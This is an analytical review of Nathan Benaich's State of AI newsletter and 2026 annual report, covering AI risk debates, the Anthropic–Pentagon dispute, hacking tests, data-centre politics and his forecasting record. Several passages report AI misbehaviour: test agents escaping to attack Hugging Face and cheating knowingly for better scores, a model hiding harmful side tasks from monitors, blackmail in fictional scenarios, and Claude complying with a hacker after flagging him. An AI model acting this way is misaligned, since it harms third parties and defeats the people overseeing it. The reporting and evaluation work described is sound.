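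Nate Soares, an AI researcher, has remained convinced that the danger is extreme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that companies train AI systems without being able to choose precisely what those systems will want. A machine far more capable than people could pursue aims that leave no room for us, and we would not get a second attempt. On this view, the clumsiness of agents in 2024 is weak evidence about the danger, because the argument concerns much more capable systems. The argument depends on whether anyone can build such systems soon and whether training goes wrong in this way, and many researchers doubt Soares and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by observing that everyone else had "moved on".

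There is some evidence that they had. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites a survey of over 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. According to the essay, this does not make the risk any smaller. After the February 2025 summit in Paris, *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* also made a political complaint, that the French and American governments had abandoned the work begun in Britain.

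The "vibe shift" of January 2025 was real, but the calm that followed did not last. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and the warning spread very widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thought the argument was old but its reach and the political climate were new. Leaders of several labs have also signed a statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking for tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

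### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By 2026 the newsletter covered safety as a dispute over who controls the technology. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department but barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February Benaich wrote on Air Street Press that a lab's stated policy "doesn't mean much" once a defence secretary criticises the lab on television. He called the pressure on labs "quite a vibe shift from even a year ago", when by his account they had avoided the military, but the January 2025 essay had already reported that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were allowing military use.

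According to the April issue on Air Street Press, Anthropic kept its restrictions, and on 27 February the White House ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products within six months. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which reportedly contained similar limits, and Altman later described added wording on domestic surveillance. On 5 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued four days later, and on 26 March a federal court stopped the government from punishing it further while the case continued.

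Benaich's chronology is clear but leaves out a large part of the threat to Anthropic. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that the government also banned businesses that used Anthropic's products from government contracts. Losing every customer that sells to the government could hurt Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million contract, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

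Benaich concluded that the affair "established a precedent" for retaliating against AI companies over their policies. It was too early to know what precedent the affair would set, because a court order was blocking the punishment. The May issue doesn't mention the case. Benaich, who invests in defence companies, calls the conflict a "genuine dilemma" but never says whether he thinks Anthropic's two restrictions were right.

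### Sabotage and incoherence

In the same April issue, Benaich took technical warnings more seriously than the firm had in January 2025. Anthropic had assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work with catastrophic results, and put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Benaich wrote that this should "unsettle anyone paying attention".

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the overall conclusion but reported that several of the supporting claims lacked enough experimental evidence. It also said it was unclear how far the model was from ASL-4, the level at which Anthropic's own rules require much stronger safeguards. Benaich did well to include these reservations, because "very low" is less reassuring when part of the argument is untested and nobody knows how much margin remains for the next model. He adds that Opus 4.6 had "knowingly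 supported, in small ways," work towards chemical weapons during testing. This is a separate problem from sabotage, because it involves the model being too willing to help a user.

He then summarises *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by Anthropic's alignment team that splits a model's errors into bias and variance. If you ask a model the same question many times, bias is the part of the error that stays the same, and variance is the scatter between its answers. For numerical answers, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. The team found variance made up more of the error on harder tasks and over longer chains of reasoning, meaning the failures became more incoherent.

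Benaich summarizes the finding as models being "less deceptively scheming and more chaotically unreliable". The result doesn't quite show that, because it concerns the share of error that is incoherent. If the squared bias stays at 4 while the variance rises from 1 to 12, the incoherent share goes from 20% to 75%, but the systematic error stays the same. Bias also isn't the same as scheming, since a model can be consistently wrong through ignorance. And if a model deceived people only on rare, important occasions, the average would hardly change. Benaich adds that whether the finding is reassuring "depends on your threat model", which is a better summary than his first.

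In May he covered a post by Anthropic on training models to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He noted that the post was candid about the point at which Anthropic would have to trust a model's judgement on questions the company could not check. If that trust were misplaced, the model could pass its own faults on to its successors. But as in the January 2025 essay, Benaich turned from the danger to its politics, concluding that Anthropic was "building the political case" for continued progress under safety supervision.

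### From brittle agents to working hackers

The clearest change since January 2025 is in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. In the April issue on Air Street Press, Benaich reported that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same amount of computing. The best attempt reached step 22.

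A month later he reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With so few runs, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance, and the true success rate of either could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Benaich twice pointed out that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company.

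He also reported that offensive ability was doubling every four months, compared with every seven at the end of 2025. That raises yearly growth from about threefold to eightfold. He doesn't explain what is doubling, but it is presumably the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person.

Real attacks had already begun. The April issue describes a hacker who used Claude for over a month to steal 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data, including 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first flagged the requests as malicious, then complied. Only a year or so earlier, Benaich's firm had called agents too brittle for many sophisticated attacks, and he doesn't revisit that judgement. The same issue reports a March demonstration by the security startup CodeWall, whose AI agent took two hours to break into an internal chatbot at the consultancy McKinsey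 and reach 46.5 million chat messages. The agent used SQL injection, which hides database commands in ordinary input. Benaich points out that such weaknesses date from the early 2000s and that AI can now exploit them "at machine speed". Standard precautions against SQL injection are just as old, so the case is better evidence of how fast agents can find neglected flaws than of any new method of attack.

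His policy views do not yet account for this. He welcomed Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them, and wrote that such abilities are useful for defence "if you can control who gets access". In the next issue he celebrated Chinese open-weight models that had nearly matched the best American ones at coding, but he did not connect this to his point about access. Coding skill is a large part of hacking, and access to these models cannot be controlled because anyone can download them.

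In 2026, Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* warned that new American regulation might restrict open models, perhaps by accident. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, answered Anthropic's case for tighter rules by citing an incident that July involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The incident arose from models that OpenAI was running on an internal test of hacking ability, and no open-weight model was involved. It shows that keeping a model closed is not enough to make it safe. But it doesn't settle whether it is wise to publish a model that can take over a company's network. Nor does Benaich's early defence of open models, which he wrote when the main worry was a recipe for a bioweapon.

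## From the monthly issues to the annual State of AI Report

Benaich and Ian Hogarth, another investor, started the annual report in 2018 and wrote the first five editions together. Hogarth then left to lead the British government's AI Safety Taskforce, as Air Street Press explained, and Benaich has led the report since 2023. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an index of the editions, lists 114 pages for 2022 and 313 for 2025. The 2026 edition has 244.

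The annual report has sections on research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The earliest editions had a section on talent, and safety first got its own section in *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022). Benaich's firm later recalled that its estimates of how many people worked on alignment had upset a few technology companies, but that none would supply a more accurate number.

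### The software sell-off

In his October 2026 letter, Benaich writes that much of the work goes into choosing stories, checking the evidence and debating it with researchers and founders. He recommends the newsletter as a way to follow events between editions of the annual report, but he has not described it as a first draft of the report. That link is an inference from the material they share, and some overlap is inevitable when one person covers the same year twice.

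The monthly issues and the annual report overlap most clearly in their coverage of a fall in software shares. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that operates a computer and does office work, and followed it with plug-ins for law, finance and marketing. Investors feared that businesses would stop paying for software subscriptions if agents could do the same jobs. In the February issue on Air Street Press, Benaich reported that software companies had lost nearly $285 billion of market value in two weeks. He repeated the figure in the October report in almost the same words.

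Benaich's interpretation changed more than his numbers did. In February he argued that the subscription revenue behind high software valuations was "not safe", and said he had been investing on this theory for some time. He thought that whether the sell-off had gone too far would depend on whether the next company results showed customers leaving.

By October the shares had recovered sharply, and Benaich was more cautious. He wrote that agents might weaken an established company's pricing power, enlarge its market or help a competitor, and that investors would have to decide which before the answer appeared in revenue. He doesn't say in the letter whether customers had left, which was his own test, although software companies had published at least two more sets of quarterly results by then. An annual review was the natural place to apply that test.

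### Respondents and researchers from the mailing list

The newsletter also supplies the annual report with survey respondents. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) included the first survey of AI practitioners, which Benaich had advertised to subscribers. According to Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*, 1,183 people took part between July and September 2025, and over 90% of them were highly educated. About 95% used AI at work or at home, and 92% said it had made them more productive.

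The Outlook Business headline presents this as a claim about working professionals in general. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, objected that the share of professionals who use AI is obviously not 95% and called the results "heavily skewed". According to Benaich's own page on the 2025 edition, the findings describe engaged practitioners and are not an adoption rate for the population. People who subscribe to an AI newsletter are much more likely than their colleagues to use AI, so the 95% mostly describes his audience. The survey is more useful for learning what such people pay for and what obstacles they face.

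Benaich kept the survey open. He advertised it as having "over 1,400 respondents" in both the December 2025 issue on Air Street Press and the February issue, so either few people responded in between or he reused the notice. He doesn't mention the survey in his letter on the 2026 report.

In the spring Benaich asked subscribers to apply as research analysts for the next edition. *Full Reference for LLMs*, a summary of the report's website meant for AI models, advertises about 30 days of work between July and September for up to $3,000. The duties include researching developments, making charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating the outside reviewers. This is the best description of how the annual report is made, and it suggests that a temporary assistant does some of the checking for at most about $100 a day.

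### What the annual report adds

Even so, the reviewers and the extra months seem to help. In November 2025, Benaich dismissed the Apply AI plan by comparing it with American and Asian spending. In October 2026, he similarly compares the capital spending of the four American cloud giants with the EU's first €1 billion for large AI computing centres, but he warns that these are different measures and that the EU programme is only part of European investment.

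He is also more careful about causes. He uses data from the financial software company Standard Metrics to compare companies built around AI with similar companies that had added AI to existing software. Among those with $1 million to $20 million in annualised revenue, the top quarter of companies built around AI grew by more than 256% a year, while the top quarter of those that had added it grew by more than 90%. He adds that this doesn't prove that AI causes the growth, "but I suspect that it does". An investor in such companies would naturally suspect this, so it helps that he separates the suspicion from the data.

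The biggest additions are in safety. In the spring issues, Benaich covered Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, its dispute with the Pentagon and hacking tests on simulated networks. The October letter adds an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, by agents from OpenAI's internal hacking tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and the agents reached the internet, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private repositories.

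METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents had joined in after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some recognised that cheating was unethical and outside their instructions, but did it anyway. In April Benaich had summarised a study as showing that models were less scheming and more chaotic. It is hard to call these agents merely chaotic, because they were attacking a third party to get a better score.

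The incident also led Benaich to a connection between open-weight models and computer security that he had missed in the spring. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, commercial models refused its requests because they contained attack code, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Benaich concludes that open-weight models strengthen both attackers and defenders, and that the leading labs need to give defenders dependable access to their models.

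In OpenAI's sabotage tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at hiding harmful side tasks from monitors that read only its written reasoning, but it almost never succeeded when the monitors could also see its actions. After Anthropic trained a model on explanations of its values and stories illustrating them, the model's rate of blackmail in fictional scenarios fell from 65% to 19%. Benaich notes that nobody has yet shown whether this improvement carries over to real use.

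No issue of the newsletter seems to have come out after May, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack in July.

### The data-centre prediction

Local opposition to data centres appeared first in the annual report, then in the newsletter, and then in the annual report again. The 2025 report said that opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion. It also predicted that the backlash would take the US "by storm" and sway some midterm and governors' elections in 2026.

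In February Benaich listed bills in six states and wrote that they "add weight" to the prediction. He called it a prediction from the 2026 report, presumably because it was about 2026. In the April issue on Air Street Press he counted at least 11 states, with Maine likely to be the first to pause construction, and wrote that the backlash was "arriving faster than expected". The bills showed that politicians had noticed the opposition, but not that it would change how people voted.

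In October he had better evidence of public opinion, including a March Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. He also cited the research firm Data Center Watch, which counted at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion in total, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter.

He leaves out the first quarter, which was much worse. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that this matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025. The second-quarter figure is still high, but it is down by nearly half. Someone who read only Benaich's letter would probably assume the disruption was still growing.

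The annual report came out on 8 October, almost four weeks before the elections, so Benaich could not settle the prediction and graded it a partial hit. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which includes the full scorecard, notes that data centres had become a campaign issue and that their critics had won primaries.

A separate State of AI Report essay, *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, would count the prediction as a hit only if an advertisement, debate, poll, platform or post-election analysis showed that an AI project "materially shaped" a race in 2026. It treats the 2025 elections in Virginia and Georgia, where power bills and data centres were prominent, only as early signs, which is commendably strict because they would have been easy to count.

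The elections do not seem to have clearly borne out the prediction. Before the vote, Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* described a Senate primary in Michigan in which the candidates differed over regulating data centres. Afterwards, its *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. "Partially correct" looks about right as a grade, but the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes the prediction among the successes, while acknowledging the lower grade.

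### Two out of ten by December

Benaich had told subscribers much earlier, in the December 2025 issue, that "we're already 2/10 correct". He sent that issue on 30 November, when the predictions were only seven weeks old. He did not name the two predictions, but linked to the evidence with the words "this and this".

That month's news suggests two candidates. One is the prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery. The issue describes Kosmos, an AI scientist made by Edison Scientific, and the scorecard later cites the company under that prediction. The other candidate relates to the elections that Virginia and Georgia had just held. If Benaich meant these two, he later graded both as partial hits.

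In the final scorecard, Benaich graded the ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The number of hits matches the December claim, but at least one hit is based on later evidence. Benaich had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and he graded this a hit because Kimi K3 reached first place for web programming on the ranking site Arena in July 2026.

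In February he brought up another prediction, that an attack by agents or deepfakes would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. His evidence was that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, was full of security holes. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September, but no attack had prompted the discussion, so this prediction too became a partial hit. In these issues, Benaich mentions predictions when the news supports them and leaves out the ones that were going badly, such as the prediction that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most watched on Twitch.

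### The record since 2018

In July 2026, Benaich's reference page gave a total of 59 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2024 reports. The State of AI Report's accuracy page, which he has updated since October, gives the same totals for those editions, so he doesn't appear to have changed any older grades. The ten predictions from 2025 bring the full record to 69.

| Report years | Graded | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
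|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The total rate is 33 out of 69 if only full hits count, and 39.5 out of 69 if each partial hit counts as half. The 2025 set has the lowest share of full hits of any year. It also has five partial hits, while no earlier year had more than two.

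Benaich was best at predicting what companies and researchers would do. In the July figures, with half credit, he scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics and on investment, though there were only four investment predictions. Many of the misses came true later. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. This was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

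### How far to trust the grades

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions. Its accuracy page says so and advises readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". Some of the full hits also deserve suspicion. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a small model would match the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as a hit, but the model they cited met neither condition. It scored 89.53% against a record of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters.

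The page also includes a promise that Benaich never edits a prediction's wording after publication. But according to the scorecard, the 2024 report "broadened" a prediction about a large AI company acquiring a maker of chips for running models, so that building one would also count, and Benaich then graded the prediction a hit.

Benaich was also generous in scoring one of the two latest hits, his prediction that a major lab would return to open models to win over the US administration. His evidence includes model releases by Nvidia and by Poolside, one of his portfolio companies. Neither is obviously a major lab returning to openness, and the scorecard contains no evidence about the companies' motives.

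If all three of these hits became partial hits, the strict rate would fall from 48% to 43%, and the rate with half credit for partial hits would fall from 57% to 55%, so lenient grading has only a small effect on the overall rates. The grades are also inconsistent, though not always in Benaich's favour. In 2024 he gave a partial hit to a prediction about an investigation into election misuse, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." In the same year he graded a prediction about a $1 billion training run as a miss because it had not happened "yet".

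The lack of probabilities is a bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. Suppose two forecasters each make ten predictions, and five of each forecaster's predictions come true. If one gave every prediction a 50% chance and the other gave every prediction a 90% chance, the first judged the odds correctly and the second was badly overconfident. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between each prediction's probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and here the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.41.

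The accuracy page argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unlikely events. This is fair for many of them, including the correct prediction that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. But the page also says that predicting "nothing unusual happens" would be uninformative, and at least three of the correct predictions are close to that: that Nvidia's rivals would not significantly weaken its position, that global AI governance would make limited progress, and that self-driving cars would largely remain in development.

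Outside forecasts could provide a better comparison. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), 30 forecasters predicted how many of their own predictions the report's authors would judge correct. The scorecard lists four of the eight as correct. Readers can now vote on the open predictions on the report's website, which could at least show whether Benaich's choices surprise his own audience.

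Most of the nine predictions for 2027 are specific enough to check. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. But the last prediction, which PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) put in its headline, is only "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but researchers disagree about the threshold. Benaich doesn't give one, so he will have to choose a definition when he grades the prediction.
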